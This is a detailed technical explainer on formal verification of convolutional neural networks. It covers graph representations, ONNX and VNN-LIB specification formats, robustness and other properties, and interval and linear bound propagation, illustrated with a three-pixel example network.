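# Formal verification of convolutional neural networks with graph representations: what property checking can and cannot establish

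## Convolutional networks, their graphs and the verification question

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image, or other data laid out on a grid, into an output such as a list of scores, one for each thing the image might show. It applies a series of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Formal verification of a CNN means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. For example, a road-sign classifier might have to keep its answer when any pixels of one photograph get slightly brighter or darker. Such a set usually contains infinitely many images, so nobody can test them one by one. Programs called verifiers instead analyze the arithmetic itself, and they need the network represented as a graph that shows which steps feed into which.

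### What the layers compute

A digital image is an array of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels (red, green and blue for a colour photograph). A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, across this array. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map. A layer usually has many filters, each producing one feature map, and these maps become the channels of the next layer's input. When the input has several channels, a filter has a separate slice of weights for each, and the layer adds the results across channels.

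The size of the output depends on the stride, which is the distance the filter moves between positions, and on the padding, which is a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive an output width of (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 3×3 filter on a 5×5 image with a padding of 1 and a stride of 2 therefore gives a 3×3 feature map.

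Convolution is linear, which is useful for verification. It only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. Dumoulin and Visin illustrate this with a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image. If the image is unrolled into a column of 16 numbers, the convolution becomes multiplication by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where each row contains the same nine weights, in shifted positions, and seven zeros. A convolution is therefore an ordinary linear layer, restricted so that each output depends on only a few inputs and the same weights apply at every position.

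Any number of linear steps in sequence is equivalent to a single linear step. CNNs avoid this by putting a nonlinear function between convolutions, most commonly the ReLU, which is max(0, z) applied separately to each value z. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Although the ReLU is only mildly nonlinear, it causes most of the difficulty in verifying these networks.

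Pooling shrinks a feature map by sliding a window over it and keeping one number per position. Average pooling takes the mean of the window and is linear. Max pooling takes the largest value and is nonlinear, like ReLU.

Batch normalisation needs more care, because it behaves differently in training and in use. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster and more stable. During training the layer rescales each value by the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on which other images happen to be in the batch. Verification would make little sense for such a network, since its output isn't a function of the input alone. After training, fixed averages take the place of the batch's own statistics, and the layer computes

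y = γ / √(Var + ε) · x + (β − γ·E / √(Var + ε)).

Here E and Var are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because only x varies, the formula reduces to one multiplication and one addition, with the same constants at every position of a feature map, and a verifier can handle it exactly.

The last component is the residual connection. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). The deeper network did worse even on its own training data, although it could in principle copy the shallower network and let the extra layers pass their input along unchanged. They therefore added shortcuts that carry the input past some of the layers.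 A residual block computes y = F(x) + x, where F is a couple of convolutional layers and the "+ x" comes from the shortcut around them. The block adds the two sets of feature maps value by value, channel by channel; where the sizes differ, a small extra convolution on the shortcut can make them match. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and He and colleagues went on to train networks of 152 layers.

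### From layers to a graph

A CNN without shortcuts is a chain in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A chain cannot represent a residual block, because the block's input x goes to both the first layer of F and the addition at the end, and the addition takes two inputs, x and the output of F.

A computational graph can represent connections that skip layers. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, define it as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its edges are arrows and no path of arrows leads back to its start. An arrow from node i to node j means that i's result is an argument of j. Nodes with no incoming arrows hold the network's input and weights. All other nodes are operations such as convolution, addition or ReLU. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications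 using Hyperproperties*, draw the graph of one residual unit. The input x passes through batch normalisation, ReLU and convolution, then through all three again, before reaching an addition node. A second arrow goes directly from x to that node.

One could still force such a network into a chain by treating the whole block as a single layer. Researchers used to do roughly that, but they had to devise a new method by hand for every kind of block. Xu and colleagues list separate extensions of one family of bounding techniques to residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, each of which worked only for its own architecture. They compare this to deriving gradients by hand for every new design before automatic differentiation. On a general graph, a verifier needs one rule per operation, and the arrows determine how the rules combine. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator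 for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, say that their tool Luna, which computes guaranteed output bounds, stores every network as a graph because of residual connections and branches.

The graph here represents the network's computation. Verifying a graph neural network, which takes a graph such as a molecule or a social network as input, is a different problem.

### A three-pixel network

A very small CNN is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Its input is a strip of three pixels x1, x2 and x3, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It has one filter, (1, −1), with stride 1 and no padding. The filter fits in two positions and gives

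h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x2 − x3.

The network applies ReLU to both values and adds the results:

y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2).

y is the total amount by which brightness falls from left to right. For the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), h1 is 0.5 and h2 is −0.2, so y is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

Most verifiers would receive this network as a file in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX graph is a list of nodes, and each node has an operator, the names of its inputs and the names of its outputs. The file contains no separate list of arrows. An arrow exists wherever the output name of one node turns up among the inputs of another. For the three-pixel network the list could be this short:

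| Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Conv | x, w | h |
| Relu | h | r |
| ReduceSum | r | y |

The weights w = (1, −1) are stored beside the list as an "initializer", a named constant, while settings such as the stride are attributes of the Conv node. In a residual network, the name x would appear in two rows, as an input to the block's first operation and as an input to an Add node. The format requires every output name to be unique, forbids cycles, and lists each node after the nodes it depends on, so a program can evaluate the graph from top to bottom. ONNX's *BatchNormalization* operator applies the fixed formula above when its training switch is off.

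The file still describes the arrangement of operations if the trained values are removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, call this arrangement the architecture, and use "model" for the architecture together with its weights. A property proved for a model may not hold for the same architecture with different weights. The three-pixel network's output never exceeds 1 with w = (1, −1), but it reaches 2 with w = (2, −2).

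### Operations, filters and neurons

"The graph of a CNN" can mean graphs of very different sizes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that what a node stands for, a neuron or a whole convolution filter for instance, depends on the architecture and on the level of detail the user chooses. Three levels are common for CNNs:

- At the level of operations, a whole convolution is one node. ONNX stores networks like this, and "computational graph" without further comment means this level.
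- At the level of filters, each filter and the feature map (channel) it produces make up one node.
- At the level of neurons, every single number in every feature map is its own node.

A convolutional layer can have far more neurons than filters or operations. The first layer of the ImageNet networks that He and colleagues trained is one operation that applies 64 filters of size 7×7 and produces 64 feature maps of size 112×112, with 802,816 neurons in total. On a three-channel image, the layer has only 9,408 filter weights because all neurons in a feature map use the same ones, but a graph with a node for each neuron repeats those weights on more than a hundred million arrows. The three-pixel network has one convolution, one filter and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2.

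Different tasks use graphs at different levels of detail. A program that computes bounds works through the network one operation at a time. Case splitting works on individual neurons, because each split fixes the sign of one ReLU's input. Research into which parts of a vision model produce a behaviour often treats each filter as a node, because filters are large enough to interpret and few enough to analyse.

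### The verification question

Write f for the function the network computes. A property consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verification question is:

for all x in X, is f(x) in Y?

Boetius and Leue define it in this form and call an input x in X with f(x) outside Y a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) expresses the same thing as an implication: for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)), where P describes the allowed inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. Many kinds of property can be written this way, including the road-sign requirement, where X is a small region around one photograph.

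For the three-pixel network, let X be all strips with brightnesses between 0 and 1, and let the property be y ≤ 1.2. The property holds because y never exceeds 1. If brightness falls at both steps from left to right, y is the total fall, x1 − x3, which is at most 1. If it falls at only one step, y is the difference between two pixels, which is also at most 1. If it never falls, y is 0. The strip (1, 0, 0) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so y = 1 and the maximum is exactly 1. The same strip is a counterexample to the stricter property y ≤ 0.9.

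In practice, the property is written in its own file, usually in a language called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe this separation as deliberate because it lets the verifier work on the file that engineers deploy rather than a translated copy. But the meaning of the property then depends on the meaning of the network's ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group set out in 2024 to write a formal semantics for a subset of ONNX, but had announced no release date by 2026.

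A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property, which can confuse newcomers. To check that y ≤ 1.2, the file would require each pixel to lie between 0 and 1 and y to be greater than 1.2. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input meets these conditions, so the property holds. "Satisfiable" means that the property fails.

### Possible answers

A verifier can report that a property is proved, produce a counterexample, or fail to decide because it runs out of time or memory or its method is too coarse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance in the field's annual competition as one network, one property and one time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The large penalty seems about right for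 tools whose purpose is to provide a guarantee.

A reported violation is easier to check than a claim of "proved". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, and the competition's organisers do this with a fixed version of the standard program for executing ONNX files. For (1, 0, 0) and y ≤ 0.9, the check takes two subtractions and an addition. No single run can confirm a claim of "proved". When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore require the one that reports a violation to supply a working counterexample, and otherwise treat its answer as wrong.

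A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always decides whether the property holds. Neither implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A more realistic example is a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs of the three-pixel network separately. Each is at most 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is correct, but it neither proves y ≤ 1.2 nor yields a counterexample, so a verifier that cannot refine it must answer "unknown". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. A program that tries a thousand strips, finds no violation and reports "proved" is unsound, even when its answer happens to be correct.

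Verification of the networks described here can, in principle, be complete. ReLU, max pooling and the linear layers are all piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions and the network is linear on each one. Hadad and colleagues note that a verifier can solve such problems exactly if the property is also piecewise linear. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) counts the NP-completeness of the problem among the main drawbacks of complete methods. In the worst case, the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so a complete verifier with a five-minute limit will still return "unknown" fairly often. Soundness is also limited in practice. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of comparable tools, hold only up to the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

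### Why a test set doesn't settle it

The usual way to evaluate a CNN is to run it on a few thousand images and count the mistakes. This measures how well the network does on similar images. It can also disprove a property, since a single failing image is a counterexample, but it can't prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous set.

The three-pixel network shows how easily random testing can miss violations of a false property. Suppose a tester draws strips at random, with each pixel uniform between 0 and 1. About 1.4% of all strips violate y ≤ 0.9, so a batch of 100 contains no violation roughly 24% of the time. The property y ≤ 0.99 is also false, but only about 0.015% of strips violate it, so a batch of 1,000 has about an 86% chance of containing no violation. A tester who sees no violations can't distinguish these properties from y ≤ 1.2, which is true. Random testing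 may also miss inputs chosen to cause a failure, because they needn't resemble randomly drawn strips.

A proof over a continuous region of inputs covers every digital image in that region at once. Digital images have discrete pixel values, so a very small network can instead be checked on every possible input. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, the three-pixel network has 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a laptop could run them all. This is impossible for larger images. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and even if each can only stay the same or move one level up or down, a single photograph has up to 3 to the power 150,528 variants.

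Testing is still useful in verification because checking whether an input violates a property takes little computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the strategy of one entrant, Vanderbilt University's NNV tool. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with a coarse enclosure of the possible outputs, then with tighter ones, and where possible falls back on an exact computation until it has an answer or the time runs out.

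## Properties that can be written down and checked

Before a verifier can start, someone has to write the requirement as an input set X and an output set Y. Some requirements on a CNN are easy to write this way, and others take ingenuity. The requirement people usually care about most, that the network recognises what is in the picture, can't be written this way.

### Local robustness

Local robustness means that small changes to one given image don't change the predicted class. Suppose a network f gives the image x its highest score for class t. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the property as

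arg maxᵢ f(x′)ᵢ = t for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f(x′)ᵢ is the score of class i, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. X is a box around x in which each pixel value can change by up to ε, independently of the others. Y is the set of score lists in which class t has a higher score than every other class.

To search for a counterexample, the verifier negates this property and looks for an x′ in the box and a class i other than t with f(x′)ᵢ ≥ f(x′)ₜ. A tie counts as a failure because t must score strictly higher than every other class. The negated condition is an "or" over the other classes, so any one of them can provide a counterexample. One competition benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses German road signs from 43 classes, so a proof must rule out all 42 classes other than t. Its instances let each pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or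 15 brightness levels.

Adding a second score turns the three-pixel network into a classifier. Let y be the score for "edge" and a constant 0.4 be the score for "no edge". The strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) has y = 0.5, so the prediction is "edge". Moving each pixel by up to ε lowers h1 by at most 2ε, and h2 stays negative as long as ε is below 0.1. The edge score is then at least 0.5 − 2ε, so the prediction is robust for every ε below 0.05. At exactly 0.05, the strip (0.75, 0.35, 0.5) produces a tie, which is a counterexample.

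### The VNN-LIB format

For the same strip and ε = 0.04, the main part of a VNN-LIB 2.0 file looks like this:

```
(declare-network edge
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.76) (<= X[0] 0.84)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.26) (<= X[1] 0.34)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.46) (<= X[2] 0.54)))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Operators come before their arguments, and indices start at zero. The first three assertions describe the box. The last one negates the property by stating that "no edge" scores at least as high as "edge". The correct answer is "unsatisfiable", because the edge score never drops below 0.42. With ten classes, the last assertion would be an `or` of nine comparisons.

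Version 1.0 of the format had only assertions, in which variables whose names began with X stood for the input and those beginning with Y for the output. Roy and colleagues note that it had no formal semantics and no formal grammar, so tools adopted incompatible dialects. They add that users couldn't specify whether they meant exact real numbers or the rounded numbers a computer uses, and that the format assumed a single network with one input and one output.

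The last restriction led to awkward workarounds. To verify a property involving two networks, users merged the two ONNX files into one, so they were no longer verifying the files they deployed. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the acceptable output depends on the input, so the proposers had to add a skip connection that passes the input values to the output so that the property could include them.

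Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and one inequality can mix variables from all of them. A query can also constrain a hidden layer by giving the name of an intermediate result in the ONNX graph. It can mark two networks as `equal-to`, meaning they use the same model file, or `isomorphic-to`, meaning they have the same graph but possibly different weights. A verifier can then reuse bounds from one network when analysing the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to greatly reduce the computation such queries need.

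Every variable now has a type. A query that uses `float32` is about the network as a computer runs it. A query that uses `real`, as in the example, explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact numbers, and whoever writes the query accepts that the answer may be wrong because of rounding. Many existing verifiers already made this simplification, although nothing in the file indicated it.

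### Wear on aircraft bearings

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, trains CNNs to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical parts such as bearings. The input is a table of 400 to 800 sensor readings taken over a window of time. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) turned several engineering requirements for such an estimator into properties. Three of the company's networks became a competition benchmark.

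One requirement is monotonicity. If a reading that indicates wear goes up and everything else stays the same, the estimated remaining life shouldn't go up:

for all x and x′, if x′ shows at least as much wear as x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

This property compares two runs of one network, so its general form needs two copies of the network, which can be expressed with `equal-to`. The Collins benchmark predates version 2.0 and uses a local form, which fixes an input x from the test data and considers shifts of 5% to 20% away from it. Since f(x) is then a known number, one copy is enough. The local form is weaker because it can show that no shifted input gets a longer life than x does, but two shifted inputs could still be in the wrong order.

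Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with a set of local ones at the points of the test dataset. They left the question of how much this replacement misses to future work.

The benchmark's other special type is the "if-then" property, which requires the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Engineers who know bearings can write such rules because each input is a physical measurement and they know roughly what a given vibration level implies. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), used the bearing estimator as its test case and concluded that formal methods can check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but need further development for models with high-dimensional inputs. Camera images are an example of such inputs.

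### Object detection and generated images

A detector outputs boxes around objects, so it needs a different property from "the class stays the same". Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark based on the YOLOv2 detector, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. It reads a 52×52 colour image and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13×13 grid (845 in all), each with a position, a confidence and class scores. The property is that, for every allowed change to the image, the network still outputs at least one box for the original object with a confidence above a threshold.

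A counterexample must make all the boxes fail at once, so its main connective is "and" rather than the "or" used for a classifier. Different boxes can find the object in different perturbed images. The property doesn't rule out false alarms, so a network could also report a dozen objects that aren't there and still satisfy it.

In the cGAN (conditional generative adversarial network) benchmark, a network generates an image of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the requested distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The verifier receives both networks joined into one graph and has to show that, for every requested distance in a small range, the estimate lies in a slightly wider range with the same centre. This establishes that the two networks agree, but the property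 would still hold if both were wrong in the same way about what a vehicle at 20 metres looks like.

### Rotation, blur and camera motion

Rotating a photograph changes thousands of pixels, but the angle alone determines all of these changes. The box used for local robustness describes them poorly. A small rotation can turn a pixel near an edge from black to white, which is a far larger change than any reasonable ε allows. A box large enough to include that change would consist almost entirely of images that no rotation could produce.

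A change in overall brightness shows the problem on the three-pixel network. Adding the same number b, between −0.1 and 0.1, to all pixels of (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) leaves the differences h1 and h2 unchanged, so the edge score is always 0.5 and the prediction is safe. The smallest box containing all these strips lets each pixel change separately by up to 0.1, so it also contains (0.7, 0.4, 0.5), which scores only 0.3 and is classified as "no edge". A verifier checking the box would therefore report a violation that no change in overall brightness can cause.

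Brightness can be handled exactly by making b the input and putting a layer that computes x + b in front of the network. This works because the pixels depend linearly on b. It also works for blur if the parameter α mixes the original with one fixed blurred copy, (1 − α)·x + α·blur(x). If the parameter is the width of the blur, the pixels do not depend linearly on it, and some approximation is necessary.

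Rotation is nonlinear too. A program finds the value of each pixel in the rotated image by tracing it back to a point in the original, using the sine and cosine of the angle, and interpolating between the pixels around that point. As the angle grows, the point moves into a different group of neighbours and the formula changes. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) attributes the much greater difficulty of verifying geometric robustness, compared with the box version, to this nonlinearity. Its method encloses the set of transformed images with piecewise linear constraints that existing verifiers accept. These constraints can fit the true curve more closely than a box does, but the enclosure still contains images that no rotation produces. Splitting the angles into shorter ranges makes the enclosure tighter but requires one query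 per range.

A proof for the enclosure covers every real rotation in the range, since the enclosure contains them all. A counterexample may be spurious, so the user has to check whether any actual angle produces that image, or at least whether the network fails at some nearby angle.

A geometric transformation has few parameters even when the image is large. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes combined rotation, scaling and translation with four numbers (an angle, a scale factor and two shifts), and applies its method to popular classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier that runs 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones for these transformations, which is fast enough to use during training. They also used it to verify a network for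 autonomous driving.

Turning a camera changes the perspective and brings new things into view, which rotating a photograph does not. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera motion. It uses a dense point cloud measured in a room to compute what a camera would see from slightly different positions. For each small range of positions, it records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and these ranges form the box given to the verifier. The CNN must assign the same one of 20 object labels to every image in the box.

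The ranges are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, or 0.00025 degrees. About 500 such boxes end to end would cover one centimetre of movement. Because each is a plain box, a violation in MetaRoom may be an image that the camera could never take.

### Changes to the weights

So far the weights have been constants, but a property can let them vary too:

arg maxᵢ f(x; W′)ᵢ = t for all W′ with |W′ⱼ − Wⱼ| ≤ δⱼ for every weight j.

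Here the image x is fixed, and each weight can move within its own interval. The main practical reason to check this is quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. With 8 bits, a weight can take 256 values, and rounding to the nearest one moves it by at most about 0.2% of the layer's weight range. For the three-pixel network and the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), changing both filter weights by up to 0.02 leaves an edge score of at least 0.98 × 0.8 − 1.02 × 0.3 = 0.478, so the prediction stays the same. The filter uses the same two weights at both positions, so a verifier that treated each position's weights as separate unknowns would allow changes that quantisation can't cause.

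ModelStar, a component of the NNV tool, handles this kind of property for fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested it on a fully connected network that reads handwritten digits. With changes of 0.2% to the weights of one layer, ModelStar verified 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 are undecided because ModelStar over-approximates. The experiment perturbed one layer at a time, whereas quantisation usually affects all layers, and Tumlin and colleagues report that wide layers or several perturbed layers require substantially more computation. The result shows that the property can be checked, but it is weak evidence about a fully quantised CNN.

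Quantised networks often round their intermediate results as well as their weights, and ModelStar also doesn't yet model the rounding of intermediate results. When the quantised network already exists, it may be simpler to verify it directly or compare it with the original through an `isomorphic-to` query. Weight intervals are more useful when the final weights are unknown, for example because hardware faults may disturb them.

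### No formula for "contains a pedestrian"

A full specification for a pedestrian detector f would be something like "for every image x that contains a pedestrian, f(x) reports one." The condition on the output is easy to write, but the condition on the input needs a formula over pixel values that is true for exactly the images with a pedestrian in them, and nobody has one. People train CNNs for this task because they can't write the rule down. Without a formula for the input condition, even a verifier with unlimited speed couldn't check the specification.

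In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on behalf of Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) says that neural networks are good at perception, but that perception is the hardest thing to verify because of the networks' size and the requirements. For the most safety-critical functions, Cofer proposes starting with networks that read a few sensor values with known minimums and maximums, and explicitly excludes images.

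Local robustness replaces the missing formula with a person's label for one image and the assumption that this label is correct throughout a small box around it, in which each pixel changes by at most ε. This assumption is plausible when ε is small but not when it is large. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every image's box contains the same uniform grey image, so the property can't hold for two images with different labels. The verifier can't choose ε, because that requires judging how much an image can change before its label is wrong.

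Even with a sensible ε, the proof covers a new photograph only if every pixel value is within ε of the labelled image. One competition benchmark uses an ε of a single brightness level on small images with 3,072 values each. Sensor noise alone would usually put a second photograph of the same scene outside that range. Cofer distinguishes stability, which concerns small disturbances around the training points, from generalisation, which concerns new inputs between them. Robustness proofs at test images are about stability, and while they may make good generalisation more believable, they don't establish it.

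A robust network can also be wrong. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust everywhere, for any ε. Researchers usually avoid this case by starting from correctly classified test images. In use, however, camera images have no labels, and proving that a prediction is stable does not show that it is correct.

### Generators and physical parameters in place of pixels

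One approach is to let a generative model define the inputs. If g draws an image from a few numbers z, a verifier can analyse the combined network f(g(z)) for all z in a box. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator applies a learned shear distortion to a handwritten digit before a classifier labels it. In the taxiing benchmark, the four inputs are the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent all other variation in the picture. The generator turns them into a camera view, and the controller turns the view into a steering command. A property can then relate the command to the aircraft's position, as an engineer would want, which a set of pixel values can't do. The benchmark requires the command to stay close to a linear function of the inputs.

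The proof assumes that the generator draws what the camera would see at each position, and that two numbers are enough to capture the variation in light, weather and tarmac. If the generator never saw snow in training, the proof probably doesn't cover snow. One could also verify the generator, as the cGAN benchmark does, but that benchmark checks the generator's output with another trained network, which has no specification of correctness either.

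The other reply is to state properties over physical quantities such as camera position, as MetaRoom does. Cofer suggests a similar shift from "pixel space" to "scenario space", using scripted scenes and a renderer, mainly to measure how complete a training dataset is. This approach needs no learned generator, but it does need an accurate renderer and a list of parameters that includes whatever will vary in use. MetaRoom's point clouds describe rooms as they were on the day of measurement, so a proof about camera motion in one of them doesn't cover the same room with a chair moved or the curtains drawn.

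For inputs that are physical quantities, Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, proposes approximating the operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is supposed to work) by a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or gaps that contains a given set of points. Verifiers can use the hull directly as X. This treats every blend of two allowed inputs as allowed, which is often reasonable for speeds and altitudes but not for photographs, because the point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure.

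## Bounding the outputs by passing through the graph

A verifier can prove y ≤ 1.2 by finding any upper bound on y that is at most 1.2, so it does not need the exact maximum. Bound propagation computes such bounds node by node through the computational graph, using a fixed rule for each operation. The method is sound and fast, and most current verifiers use some version of it, either alone or inside a larger search. However, the bounds are usually wider than the true range of outputs, and sometimes too wide to prove the property.

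### Intervals

The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rules. For a weighted sum, the verifier calculates the upper bound using the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower bound. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both bounds.

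A convolution is linear, so the interval rule for linear layers applies to it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) expresses this rule using each interval's midpoint and radius (half its width). Convolving the midpoints with the filter and adding any bias gives the new midpoints. Convolving the radii with the absolute values of the filter's weights gives the new radii. The interval pass therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

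In the three-pixel network, every pixel has a midpoint of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5. The filter (1, −1) gives a midpoint of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and its absolute values (1, 1) give a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So h1 and h2 both lie between −1 and 1, their ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. As before, the upper bound of 2 is too coarse to prove y ≤ 1.2.

The problem arises because h1 and h2 share the middle pixel, x2. h1 can reach 1 only if x2 is 0, and h2 can reach 1 only if x2 is 1, so they cannot both reach 1 at once. The intervals record the range of each value but not their shared dependence on x2. Such sharing is common in CNNs because neighbouring filter positions overlap. With a 3×3 filter and a stride of 1, most pixels feed nine positions of every feature map.

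Residual connections cause the same problem, since the block's input reaches the addition by two routes. If F(x) = −x, the block's output x + F(x) is 0 for every input. But for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1].

### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear bounds keep the information that intervals lose. The verifier works with h1 = x1 − x2 instead of "h1 is at most 1", so terms that refer to the same pixel can cancel later. Boetius and colleagues note that linear bounds introduce no error when the network consists only of linear steps. The verifier has to approximate only the ReLUs.

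Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in the range [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so the verifier can treat them exactly. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable ReLU, whose graph has a bend inside the range. Two straight lines can enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

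The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely. Verifiers often pick 0 or 1, depending on l and u. A slope of 1 leaves less area between the two lines when u is greater than −l, and a slope of 0 leaves less when u is less than −l.

For the range [−1, 1], the upper line is (z + 1)/2, and its largest error is 0.5, at z = 0. For [−0.1, 0.1], the largest error is 0.05. Tighter ranges therefore make the lines fit unstable ReLUs more closely, and they also leave fewer ReLUs unstable.

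### The backward pass

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) both build on such pairs of lines, and Baader and colleagues describe the two methods as mathematically identical. The verifier starts from the output and repeatedly replaces each quantity with a bound in terms of earlier ones, until only pixels remain. Write r1 and r2 for the two ReLU outputs of the three-pixel network. Then

y = r1 + r2
≤ (h1 + 1)/2 + (h2 + 1)/2
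= (x1 − x2 + x2 − x3)/2 + 1
= (x1 − x3 + 2)/2
≤ 1.5.

The shared pixel x2 cancels, which makes this bound tighter than the bound of 2 from intervals. The last step sets each remaining pixel to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest, here x1 = 1 and x3 = 0. The result still doesn't prove y ≤ 1.2.

Both ReLU outputs have a positive coefficient in this calculation, so the verifier uses the upper line for each to get an upper bound on y. If a ReLU output had a negative coefficient, the verifier would have to use the lower line, because subtracting a smaller number gives a larger result. It makes this choice separately for each neuron.

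On a general graph, many paths can lead from one node to the output, and the verifier must combine them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one widely used verifier, gives the procedure for any computational graph. Each node has coefficients that start at zero, and the whole bound has one running constant.

1. Give the output a coefficient of 1 and put it in a queue. For every other node, count the operations that use its result.
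2. Take a node from the queue and replace its result with a linear bound in terms of its inputs, choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of each coefficient.
3. Add the new coefficients to those that the inputs have already received, and add the constant part to the running constant.
4. Lower the count of each input by one. An input whose count reaches zero joins the queue, unless it is an input of the whole network.
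5. When the queue is empty, the coefficients on the pixels and the running constant form a linear bound on the output.

The minimum or maximum of a linear bound over a box can be calculated directly. If the box contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of an image x₀ by at most ε, the lowest value of a·x + c is a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) use this formula for local robustness in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

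The counts in steps 1 and 4 ensure that the verifier processes a node only after every operation that uses its result. LeCates and Wu's tool Luna uses the same method. They write that a simple reverse topological order (the graph's evaluation order, reversed) wouldn't be enough. That seems mistaken, since any such order puts a node after everything that depends on it. Counting is a convenient way to produce such an order.

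#### The rule for a convolution

In step 2, a convolution needs no approximation. Each output is a weighted sum over one window of the input, so the verifier multiplies the output's coefficient by each filter weight and assigns the product to the corresponding input in that window. Where windows overlap, it adds the products for each input. It also multiplies any bias by the output's coefficient and adds the result to the running constant.

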